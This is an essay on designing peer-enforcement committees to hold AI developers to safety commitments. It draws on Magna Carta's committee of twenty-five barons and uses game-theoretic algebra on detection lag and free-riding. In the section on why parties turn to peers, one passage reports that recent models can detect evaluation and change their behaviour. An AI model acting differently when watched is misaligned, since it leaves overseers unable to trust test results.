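# Peer-enforcement committees for AI safety commitments: how to design one and when it holds

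## What a peer-enforcement committee is and what it would enforce

A peer-enforcement committee is a body through which the parties to an agreement judge whether one of them has broken it and punish violations. The parties sit on the committee themselves or control who does. Magna Carta gave this role to twenty-five barons in 1215, and industries and professions have tried versions of it since. Such committees matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, have made many public promises about safety. For most of those promises, nobody is responsible for punishing a company that breaks them.

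A peer-enforcement committee must have three features. Its judges are parties to the agreement or answer to the parties. They can impose sanctions on an offender, such as a fine, the loss of a shared benefit or expulsion. The accused is also a party to the agreement. A group of companies that acts together against an outsider is running a boycott, even if it follows a formal procedure.

A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to do or refrain from something for safety, specific enough that others can tell whether the developer kept it. A breach is conduct that the committee, using its own procedure, finds to violate a commitment. The term excludes accidents and honest disputes about a commitment's wording.

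Several familiar institutions already do part of what a peer-enforcement committee would do. Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and borrows a test from the scholar Mark Bovens that helps distinguish these institutions. An agent is accountable only if others can observe its conduct and a competent body can make it justify that conduct and impose consequences.

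A regulator can meet every part of the test. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by early 2025 had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI or machine learning. The FDA reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, consults advisory committees, and can issue recalls or withdraw its authorisation. But it makes no devices itself, its power comes from statute, and manufacturers have no vote in its decisions.

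A court is also outside the business it judges, and it acts only when someone brings a case. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges keep using the program, but it required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from treating its score as decisive. Rost points out that the court could not verify the program's method, which was a trade secret.

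An outside auditor has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it can see inside a company but can only report what it finds. In September 2026, six AI companies agreed that each would hire one to assess whether the company's safety controls work.

The kind of body most similar to a peer-enforcement committee is a forum for sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Its members are peers, as a committee's would be. They exchange information about risks and publish technical reports on good practice, but they do not judge one another.

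### Why parties turn to their peers

Parties usually rely on peer enforcement because no higher authority is able or willing to enforce their agreement. In the United States, President Donald Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. There is no international enforcement body either. In a joint statement of 21 September 2026, covered in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement does not create that institution, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

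Peers also understand the work. An engineer at a competing laboratory knows what a hurried safety test looks like and which excuses for it are plausible, while a generalist inspector might need months to learn this. Trump offered a version of this argument when he told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". However, Rost notes that recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that fix how it behaves) and training logs does not solve the problem. A rival's engineers face the same difficulty, so their expertise is more useful for judging whether a company ran the tests it had promised than for predicting what its model would do once released.

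The design has an inherent weakness, because the people who understand the work also compete in it. A rival gains customers when a competitor has to hold back a model, so it has a reason to convict on thin evidence. An ally has a reason to acquit. Nvidia, for instance, signed the September 2026 agreement alongside companies that buy its chips. Every judge is also a possible future defendant, and may read a rule leniently in the hope of the same treatment later. These biases may not cancel out. All the judges will lean towards leniency if every member feels tempted to commit the same breach, and they may all lean towards severity if one company is far ahead of the others.

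### The promises there are to enforce

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, was collected in September 2024 and lists sixteen signatories (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. By contrast, all six companies in the September 2026 agreement are American.

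Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and to explain how the company would keep the risk below them. The strongest clause covers the case where it cannot: the company then commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". (The Seoul text uses the word "breach" for a model crossing one of these thresholds. That is not yet a broken promise; the promise breaks if the company carries on regardless.)

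The text does not name a judge or set a penalty for a company that does carry on. The company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change in public. It may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though it should still share them with trusted actors.

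A committee might also enforce the frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Only the company that writes a framework signs it, and in most places nobody else can punish a departure from it, although the report adds that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. If the committee held each member to its own framework, a company could protect itself by promising little. The committee could instead hold everyone to a common minimum, but it would then be enforcing something the members had not yet agreed to.

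The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has a narrower membership and a more definite procedure. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean a machine smarter than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it alongside Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

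The companies promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company will run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking into systems.
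- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors will receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they currently have no common auditor or testing method.

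The board committee's members are directors of the company under review, and the other five signatories have no seat on it, so it is not a peer-enforcement committee. No one announced another means of enforcement either. Duball records that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that, when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct. The omission matters because the FTC is the agency most likely to enforce the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that a public promise gives the FTC grounds to punish a company that breaks it. Cato's analysts also concede that the accord does not settle who decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions the government could impose, or what happens to a new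 laboratory that never signed. Even if the FTC did act, the enforcer would be a regulator and not the other signatories. In Rugaber and colleagues' account, Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but that description includes no power to penalise anyone.

On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines for some of these commitments. CNA (2026), a Singapore broadcaster, reported the terms from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets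 First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls these "official deadlines" and the accord "nonbinding". Both descriptions are fair. The dates make part of the accord enforceable in principle, because an outsider with access to the facts could establish on 1 January whether a company had hired an auditor, though the quality of its controls would still be open to argument.

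Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI are also among ten AI companies that joined the governments of Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies' part is to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. It was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

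### How companies treated an earlier set of promises

The safeguards that AI companies agreed to with President Biden's White House offer some evidence of what happens to such promises when nobody enforces them. Seven companies signed on in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reported at the outset that regulators would not enforce the promises and that experts thought the companies were already doing much of what they had promised.

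Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched only what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. A zero can therefore mean either that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but didn't publish evidence of it.

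The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 indicators out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average on this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The individual scores they describe average 17%.) Some of this non-disclosure is defensible, because publishing security arrangements in full would help thieves.

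The results for each indicator are more informative than the ranking of companies. Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a model's capabilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that benefit them commercially, though a method that counts only publications will exaggerate the effect, because companies publish what makes them look good.

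Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The forum may deserve some credit, since it publishes guidance on how to comply, but its six members are also among the largest developers and all signed in the first round, which could also explain the gap. The seventh company in that round, Inflection, stayed outside the forum and scored 37%. This suggests that signing early does not explain the whole gap, though one company is not enough to be sure.

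The two scorers, who were colleagues working from the same documents, agreed on only 75.6% of the pairs, largely because the wording was vague. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Competitors on a committee would have money at stake and would be unlikely to agree more often. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the business of the company that makes them, and let the public verify the result. The White House Accord does poorly on public verification because the auditors report to the company's own board, so the other signatories may learn little beyond what the company chooses to tell them.

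### Repeated dealing, free-riding and credible threats

Game theory is the mathematical study of how parties act when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Three of its ideas explain why a company might break a promise it sincerely wanted everyone to keep, and what its peers can do about it. Suppose six developers each promise to test every new model for two months before release.

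The first idea is free-riding. If the testing prevents a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry, all six companies benefit, including any that skipped its own tests to release early. Each company would therefore like the other five to be careful, even if it isn't careful itself. Members can free-ride on punishment too. A company that votes to penalise an offender may lose a customer or make an enemy, while everyone benefits from the deterrent, so each member would rather let another make the accusation. This is called second-order free-riding, and it can mean that no cases are brought even when the committee has full powers to act on them.

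Repeated dealing has the opposite effect, because parties that expect to meet again can base how they treat each other later on how each behaves now. Suppose skipping the tests earns a company 10 (in any unit of money), and the others respond by excluding it from a security-sharing arrangement worth 3 to it each year. If the arrangement has one year left, skipping the tests still pays. If it has four or more, the company loses at least 12 to gain 10. Even then, skipping the tests may still pay if the company cares much less about later years than about this one, or if it believes that whoever releases first will win so decisively that the arrangement won't continue.

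All of this works only if the offender believes the others would shut it out. A threat is credible when those making it would still want to carry it out after a violation. If five developers threatened to stop buying chips from a sixth party that supplies them all, the supplier could reasonably doubt them, because the boycott would halt their own training runs first. Withholding security information hurts the punishers less, though they also lose whatever the offender used to contribute. A threat is also easier to believe if the agreement triggers the penalty automatically, so that no member has to accuse the offender.

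## The committee of twenty-five barons in Magna Carta, 1215

Magna Carta began as a peace treaty between King John of England and barons who had rebelled against him. John had lost Normandy and Anjou to the king of France in 1204, and he tripled his revenues to try to win them back, as Carpenter (2018) recounts in *Magna Carta*. He also took hostages and deprived barons of land and castles without legal process. When London joined the rebels in May 1215, he had to negotiate, and on 15 June he issued the charter at Runnymede, a meadow beside the Thames. The barons expected him to go back on it as soon as he was safely away, so clause 61, the "security clause", set up a committee of twenty-five barons. The committee had the power to use force against the king if he broke his word, but the peace collapsed within twelve weeks.

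### How clause 61 was meant to work

The Magna Carta Project, a group of historians who have translated and annotated the charter, publishes the clause in full. The barons were to choose twenty-five of the kingdom's barons, "whoever they wish", and John had no say. If a member died, left the country or could not act, the remaining members chose his replacement, so the committee could continue indefinitely without admitting anyone the king trusted.

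A case began when someone reported an offence to four of the twenty-five barons. The offender could be the king, his chief minister (the justiciar) or any royal official, and the victim could be anyone. The four went to the king, or to the justiciar if the king was abroad, and demanded that he put the matter right. If he did not do so within forty days, they referred the case to the rest of the committee.

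The twenty-five, supported by "the commune of the whole land", could then distrain the king, which meant seizing his castles, lands and possessions until he complied. They could also put pressure on him in any other way, so long as they spared John himself, his queen and his children. The seizures were to stop once the twenty-five judged that he had made amends, and everyone would then obey him as before. Courts already used distraint to recover debts, but the historian Nigel Saul points out on the website Magna Carta 800th that it was new for a king to authorise armed action against himself.

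When members disagreed or some were absent, the majority of those present decided for all. The clause set no quorum, so a poorly attended meeting could in principle have committed the whole country to a campaign against the king.

The drafters also saw that people might leave the fighting to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding. Their remedy was to let anyone in the country swear to obey the twenty-five and help them against the king, and to have John promise to compel those who did not want to swear. John kept this promise for a time. On 27 June he told his sheriffs to seize the property of anyone who had refused the oath (Vincent 2015, *A New Letter of the Twenty-Five Barons of Magna Carta*). But the remedy relied on John to raise the force that would punish him, and he could stop whenever he liked.

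Finally, John promised not to get anyone to release him from what he had granted, and agreed that any such release would be void. An earlier draft had named the pope, but the final text did not. Vincent (2015), in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215*, thinks this change toned down the wording.

Two other clauses had the committee act as a court. Under clause 55, the twenty-five were to decide which "fines" were unjust, sitting with Stephen Langton, the archbishop of Canterbury, if he could attend. These fines were payments that John had extracted in return for favours or to settle disputes. A member with a similar claim of his own had to stand down for that judgment, and the others chose and swore in a substitute. Clause 52 had the committee judge disputes over land and castles that John had confiscated. It contained no rule about standing down, although several of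 the twenty-five had lost land to him.

### Who the twenty-five were

The charter does not name the twenty-five barons. *David Carpenter on researching Magna Carta* (The Magna Carta Project, 2014) reports Carpenter's explanation that John shrewdly issued the charter before the barons had chosen the committee, which let him keep the names out of the official version. The names survive in later lists and include six earls, a count and the mayor of London. All were laymen, most belonged to the hard-line opposition, and many were related to each other or were neighbours. The barons left out even Giles de Braose, the bishop of Hereford, who had long been hostile to John.

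Saul thinks the barons wanted enforcers whose main duties would be military. One of the lists supports this view. It gives a number of knights for every man except the mayor, and Holt, Garnett and Hudson (2015), in *The Twenty-Five barons of Magna Carta, 1215*, think these numbers are probably estimates of the troops each man could bring to enforce the charter. The barons had picked men who could fight the king, and the charter also gave these men the job of judging him.

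The committee went to work at once. A letter that Vincent found in the library of Lambeth Palace shows that five of its members sent four knights into Kent to take the oaths there and attend the election of a local panel that would investigate abuses by royal officials. The barons probably sent similar letters to other counties, so that for a few weeks both they and the king governed the shires. John's foreign soldiers reportedly joked that he was now one of twenty-five kings in England. Sheriffs would normally have carried out the arrangement, but they were among the people under investigation. According to MercatorNet, the bishops seem to have stepped in to publicise the charter and keep copies safe.

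### The summer of 1215

The arrangement had some success. John returned a number of castles, and Eustace de Vesci, one of the twenty-five, recovered hunting rights in Northumberland. According to the Magna Carta Project's commentary, it is uncertain how much of this the committee achieved, since John may have made some restorations to forestall its intervention.

Other claims were much weaker. William de Mowbray, another of the twenty-five, wanted York Castle and the king's forest in Yorkshire, and relied on the findings of an inquest that probably never took place. John successfully resisted him. Nicholas de Stuteville wanted Knaresborough Castle, which John had held since 1205 as security for a huge debt that Stuteville never paid. The committee awarded Stuteville the castle anyway. On 30 September three of its earls wrote to the castle's keeper, Brian de Lisle, threatening his body, lands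 and goods if he did not give it up. They also told Robert de Ros, a fellow member who had charge of Yorkshire, to have the county help recover the castle, but Stuteville did not get it back.

The most serious quarrel was over London. A separate treaty of about 19 June, described in Vincent's *Magna Carta and Peace*, let the barons hold the city and Archbishop Langton hold the Tower of London until 15 August. John would get both back if by then he had restored everything he had offered to restore and everything a majority of the twenty-five judged he owed. Otherwise, the barons and the archbishop could keep them until he did. So the barons who held the city also decided whether they had to return it. Vincent thinks Langton was not neutral either, since at least three of the four knights sent into Kent held land from him.

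By July both sides had grounds for complaint. At a conference in Oxford the barons refused to give John written pledges of loyalty. Langton, other bishops and the pope's clerk Pandulf then certified that the barons had promised at Runnymede to give John any security he wanted except castles or hostages. In the north, people were raiding royal manors, selling the king's timber and slaughtering his game. Three of the twenty-five held royal castles that John was asking them to surrender. John, for his part, left Philip Mark in office as sheriff of Nottingham, although the charter barred Mark by name. Vincent's *Conference at Oxford* describes all these events. Under clause 61, the barons could take Philip Mark's case to four of their own number and start the forty-day period for redress, but John had no one to complain to about the castles, the timber or the pledges.

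John complained to Pope Innocent III, who was his feudal overlord. Two years earlier, to end a long dispute with the Church, John had made England a papal fief, which he held in return for 1,000 marks a year. Vincent thinks that a royal agent set out for Rome in July, which would mean that John took no more than about six weeks to break his promise not to seek a release. On 24 August Innocent declared the charter void for ever. He said that the barons had extracted it by "violence and fear", acted as "judges and executors in their own suit", and turned down alternatives, including a panel of four men from each side who would decide the dispute together with the pope. John had also taken a crusader's vow, and Innocent feared for the crusade. Innocent forbade John to keep the agreement even if John wanted to. Historians still disagree about which ground mattered most; *Pope Innocent III and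 the Annulment of Magna Carta* (2018) looks for the answer in the Church's law of oaths.

However, the annulment did not start the war. Letters took four or five weeks to travel between England and the papal court, so it cannot have reached England much before late September. On 5 September, John's letters already described the country as at war. That same day, papal commissioners at Dover published an excommunication of the rebels, on orders Innocent had written before he heard of Runnymede. The barons invited Louis, the eldest son of the French king, to lead an invasion. John died in October 1216, and his supporters won the war in 1217 on behalf of his nine-year-old son, Henry III.

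### Why the committee failed

Many historians begin with John's bad faith. In Carpenter's account, John hoped the rebels would disarm and go home, leaving the charter as a vague symbol of good government, and never meant anyone to enforce it. The rebels did not disarm. A letter of July 1215, which Vincent lists among the few that survive, summons William d'Aubigny, a member of the twenty-five, to a tournament near London, with a bear as the prize, and warns him of a threat to the city.

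The barons wrote clause 61 because they expected John to break his word, so his well-documented bad faith does not fully explain why the clause failed. The remaining question is why it did not work against the kind of king it was written for.

The charter's vague terms were part of the problem. *From distraint to war* (Holt, Garnett and Hudson, 2015) argues that this imprecision made agreement possible in June but then led to increasingly bitter disputes over how to apply the charter. The charter did not define an unjust fine or an unlawful confiscation, or say what should happen if the twenty-five seized the king's castles and he still refused to give in. The barons' position was that the twenty-five would define the terms and the seizures would go on until he yielded. A trusted court might have settled the meaning of "unjust" case by case, but John was never likely to accept a definition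 from barons such as Mowbray and de Vesci.

The committee's partisan membership also gave Innocent one of his best arguments against the charter. A balanced committee might still not have saved the peace. John had castles, money and mercenaries, and he could have defied eight fair-minded arbitrators as easily as twenty-five hostile barons. But he would have found it harder to present his defiance as self-defence, and the barons who stayed loyal to him might have been more reluctant to fight for him.

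The sanction seems to me the deeper fault, and the hardest to put down to the personalities involved.

Clause 61 provided no step between a request for redress and the seizure of royal castles. Seizing a castle that the king garrisons is an act of war, even if a charter authorises it and the king himself is spared. Every unresolved complaint, however small, therefore led either to war or to nothing. The barons would also have suffered in a war, which affects whether their threat was credible.

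The pope made defiance less risky for John. His ruling came too late to cause the fighting, but John knew in June that the pope, his overlord, would probably take his side, and this must have affected how seriously he took the forty-day deadline for redress.

### What replaced the committee

Henry III's guardians reissued Magna Carta in November 1216, during the war, to win back barons who had sided with Louis, according to Carpenter in History Revealed's *Do you know the correct date of Magna Carta?* They cut about a third of the text, including the security clause, as Vincent notes in *Magna Carta*. The pope's legate in England, Guala Bicchieri, sealed this version and another in 1217, so the papacy was now endorsing much of a document it had condemned fifteen months before the 1216 reissue. This is good evidence that the committee had been a large part of the objection. It isn't proof,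 because the guardians had also dropped other radical clauses and John was no longer alive to object.

The new arrangement relied on money and the Church. In 1225 Henry issued the charter again in return for a tax of one-fifteenth of the value of movable goods, and Langton and his bishops excommunicated anyone who violated it. Later kings confirmed it on similar terms. According to the National Archives Foundation's *Magna Carta*, Edward I, in debt from foreign wars, imposed harsh new taxes in 1297, and the confrontation that followed ended with the charter being reissued and entered on the official Statute Rolls for the first time.

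Withholding a tax has two advantages over seizing a castle: the punishers keep their money, and they can do it again the next time the king needs funds. Excommunication put the Church's authority behind the charter instead of against it. Neither method was reliable. Kings had to confirm the charter so often partly because they kept breaking it, and a pope could still undo their promises, as Clement V did in 1305 when he released Edward from his concessions.

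### Later attempts in England and Hungary

In 1258 Henry III's barons tried again, with a better method of selection. Under the Provisions of Oxford, a reform plan drawn up that summer, there were twelve men from the king's side and twelve from the barons'. Each group picked two men from the other, and those four chose a council of fifteen to direct the king's government. The council supervised the chief ministers, so it could prevent an abuse instead of waiting for one and then raising an army.

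The fifteen were still mostly the barons' men, but the scheme held for about three years, compared with twelve weeks in 1215. Fairer selection and earlier intervention may have helped it last longer, although Henry was also a weaker opponent than his father. Neither change prevented an outside authority from cancelling the agreement, as had happened in 1215. In 1261 Pope Alexander IV released Henry from his oath to the Provisions, and in January 1264 Louis IX of France, whom both sides had accepted as arbitrator, annulled them. Civil war followed, and the king's party won it at Evesham in 1265.

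Hungary's Golden Bull of 1222 created a right of resistance without a committee to enforce it. King Andrew II allowed his bishops and nobles to resist him or his successors, together or individually, if they broke its terms, and promised that resistance would not count as treason. The Bull set out no complaint procedure, deadline or vote. The right was difficult to use because each noble had to decide alone whether the king had broken his word and whether anyone else would join in. When Andrew reissued the Bull in 1231, he replaced the clause with a power for the archbishop of Esztergom to excommunicate him. The next year the archbishop put the kingdom under an interdict, which suspended most religious services, and excommunicated some of the king's advisers. In 1233 Andrew came to terms with a papal legate. Limited penalties imposed by one identifiable person had achieved a result that a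 general right to resist had not.

### Which faults carry over to companies

The problem of a one-sided bench applies only partly to a committee of AI developers, because its members could all face cases themselves, whereas nobody could bring a case against a baron under clause 61. A company far ahead of the rest would still be in a position much like John's. One way to limit the damage is the Oxford method, in which each camp picks from the other's candidates.

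Clause 55's rule on standing down would need to change because it assumed that only some members would have a similar claim. Among a handful of direct competitors, almost every member has a stake in the verdict, and a substitute chosen by the remaining members would often have the same interest. Substitutes would have to come from outside the industry.

Vague terms are as dangerous for companies as they were for the barons. The White House Accord's "robust" internal controls are as open to interpretation as Magna Carta's "unjust" fines. The barons at least had a fixed period for redress of forty days. That suits a dispute about land, because the land will still be there afterwards, but a developer could release a model in that time, and if it published the weights, nobody could recall them. A committee for AI would need to be able to order a temporary halt while it heard the case.

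Copying the London treaty would be a mistake in any industry. If members put down a deposit to guarantee good behaviour, neither the accusers nor the accusers' friends should hold it or decide when to return it.

Companies can't besiege one another, so uncapped retaliation, the worst fault of the 1215 committee, would not lead to civil war here, though capping it is still a serious design problem. An aggrieved developer can sue, leave, hire away a rival's staff or cut its prices, and its peers can impose penalties short of ruin, such as fines or suspension from a shared service. It is more likely that penalties will be too weak and a rich company will treat them as a business expense. Thirteenth-century taxpayers had leverage because the king repeatedly needed their money. Developers would need to control something that each member needs repeatedly and can't easily get elsewhere, and information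 about security threats may not be valuable enough.

The outside authority matters more for companies than it did for John. He had to send to Italy and wait about two months for an answer. An American developer can ask a federal court for an urgent order within days, or lobby a government that may want its models released. A promise among the members never to appeal would not bind a regulator, just as John's promise did not bind the pope. But the legate's seal on the 1216 charter shows that the same authority can also strengthen an agreement. Developers would do better to get a government to approve the committee's powers before its first case than to hope that nobody challenges those powers afterwards.

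## Checking whether the commitment can hold

Government approval can protect a committee's powers, but it doesn't give members a reason to keep their promise or to punish a member that breaks it. For the promise to hold, each member has to expect to lose more than it gains by breaking it. After a breach, enough of the others have to prefer punishing the offender to letting the matter drop. A designer can check both conditions with a little algebra before drafting any rules.

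### When a member will keep its promise

In the earlier example, developers promise to test every new model for two months before release. A company that keeps the promise along with everyone else earns c each quarter. While it secretly skips the tests, it earns c + g, where g is the extra gain from the breach. The others act after k quarters. This detection lag includes the time they need to discover the facts and reach a decision. From then on, the offender earns only p each quarter, because the others have taken something away from it.

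Money that arrives later is worth less today. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of one unit of money due next quarter. A company with a δ of 0.97 values 100 due next quarter at 97 today, which is equivalent to requiring a return of about 13% a year.

An income of 1 a quarter for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. The first k quarters account for (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) of that, and everything afterwards for δ^k/(1 − δ). The breach therefore brings in g(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) before the others respond, and costs δ^k(c − p)/(1 − δ) from then on. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns them into averages per quarter and gives the condition under which compliance pays:

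g(1 − δ^k) ≤ δ^k(c − p)

Suppose that skipping the tests earns an extra 20 a quarter and that punishment costs 10 a quarter.

| Chance each quarter that the contest ends | δ | Detection lag | Gain: g(1 − δ^k) | Loss: δ^k(c − p) | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1 quarter | 0.6 | 9.7 | Yes |
| None | 0.97 | 4 quarters | 2.3 | 8.9 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.776 | 1 quarter | 4.5 | 7.8 | Yes |
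| 20% | 0.776 | 4 quarters | 12.7 | 3.6 | No |

In the first two rows, complying is comfortably better than breaking the commitment, even though the penalty per quarter is only half the gain. This is because the penalty continues indefinitely, while the gain lasts at most a year.

The other two rows add a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends for good, perhaps because one developer pulls so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter, or because a government takes over the work. After that, exclusion from a shared arrangement does the company no harm. The company therefore multiplies its discount factor by the 80% chance that there will be a next quarter, which lowers δ to 0.776. The promise still holds with a one-quarter lag but fails badly with a one-year lag. The 20% is only an illustration. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same figure in a simulated race between AI companies,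 though it guarantees the first five rounds, so the race lasts nine rounds on average.

Rearranging the condition gives δ^k ≥ g/(g + c − p), so δ^k must be at least two-thirds here. If the contest will go on indefinitely, the others can take up to 13 quarters to respond. With the 20% chance of an ending, they have less than five months. With the same 20% chance, a committee that takes a year to respond would need a penalty of about 35 a quarter instead of 10, and peers may have nothing that valuable to withhold.

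### What the inequality leaves out

The table's most serious omission is that a breach can itself make the contest end sooner. The table uses the same 20% whether or not anyone cheats, but a developer usually skips safety work to get ahead, and getting far enough ahead is one of the ways the contest ends. In total present value, the breach in the third row gains 20 and costs about 35, a margin of roughly 15 in favour of compliance. If the breach also adds ten percentage points to the chance that the company wins outright by the end of that quarter, it eliminates that margin when winning is worth about 150 more to the company than carrying on under punishment. A company that expects the winner to dominate the world economy would value winning far more than that. Peers can't deter such a company with a penalty that takes effect only if it fails to win.

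*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to agreements between states. It treats an agreement as more stable if being the first to defect adds less to a state's chance of winning the race. Companies could use that test when they choose what to promise. Breaking a promise to delay a release by two months may improve a company's chances much less than breaking a promise to halt a training run, so the promise to delay would be easier for a committee to enforce.

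The contest could also end in a disaster that ruins everyone, which makes compliance more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each race, pause or move at any speed in between, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper examines when the firms will choose pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

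In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing holds depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would gain by changing its behaviour even if the other did not, and pacing holds without any government involvement. In the middle range, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. A committee would probably be most useful there, because it could help the firms settle on pacing. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and the case for pacing would be stronger if they also cared about the public. The detection lag has the same role in the model as in the table. If a firm can hide new capabilities for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

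The inputs also change while an agreement is running. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries that both keep accumulating chips. A country that secretly resumed work would therefore need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. In month 19, that time falls below 6.9 months, and deterring a secret advance then takes more monitoring than the two sides are willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause viable until month 32, while doubling it would rule out a pause from the start. Gan assumes the payoffs and presents the figures as illustrations. But companies also buy chips during a pause, so a committee would have to redo its calculations every few months.

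*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, divides the incentive to race into three parts: a company discounts the future, it ignores the danger to others, and it wants to arrive first. A sanction can offset the last two, but it cannot make a company more patient. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years, or a firm that will run out of cash within months, may have a much lower δ than the shareholders would like. The inequality also assumes that monitoring never mistakes an accident for a breach.

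### When the others will punish

Punishing also costs the punishers something, and s stands for what one member loses by taking part. Against it a member sets V, the value to it of keeping the agreement alive. But the agreement may survive without this member's help, or collapse in spite of it. So V counts only in proportion to π, the chance that the member's own part decides the outcome. The member will punish if

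s ≤ πV

Suppose that each loyal member would lose 10 a quarter after a collapse, starting next quarter, and would lose 5 once by taking part in the sanction. If the contest will go on indefinitely, V is about 323, and a member will take part even with a 1.5% chance of being decisive. With the 20% chance of an ending, V falls to about 35, and the member needs a 14% chance. A short horizon therefore weakens the punishers' resolve as well as the offender's.

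Suppose five members face one offender, and a sanction works only if at least three of them join. A member is decisive only if exactly two of the other four join. If each of those four joins with 80% probability, this happens 15% of the time, which is just enough to make joining worthwhile. If each joins with 90% probability, it happens only 5% of the time, and the member does better to stay out. This is second-order free-riding, in which a member has less reason to help punish the offender when it is more confident that the others will. If the sanction required all five members, each would be decisive 66% of the time when the others join with 90% probability, but a single friend of the offender could block the sanction.

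In laboratory experiments reviewed in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014), people sometimes punish bad behaviour at their own expense. A board that answers to shareholders may be less willing to do so.

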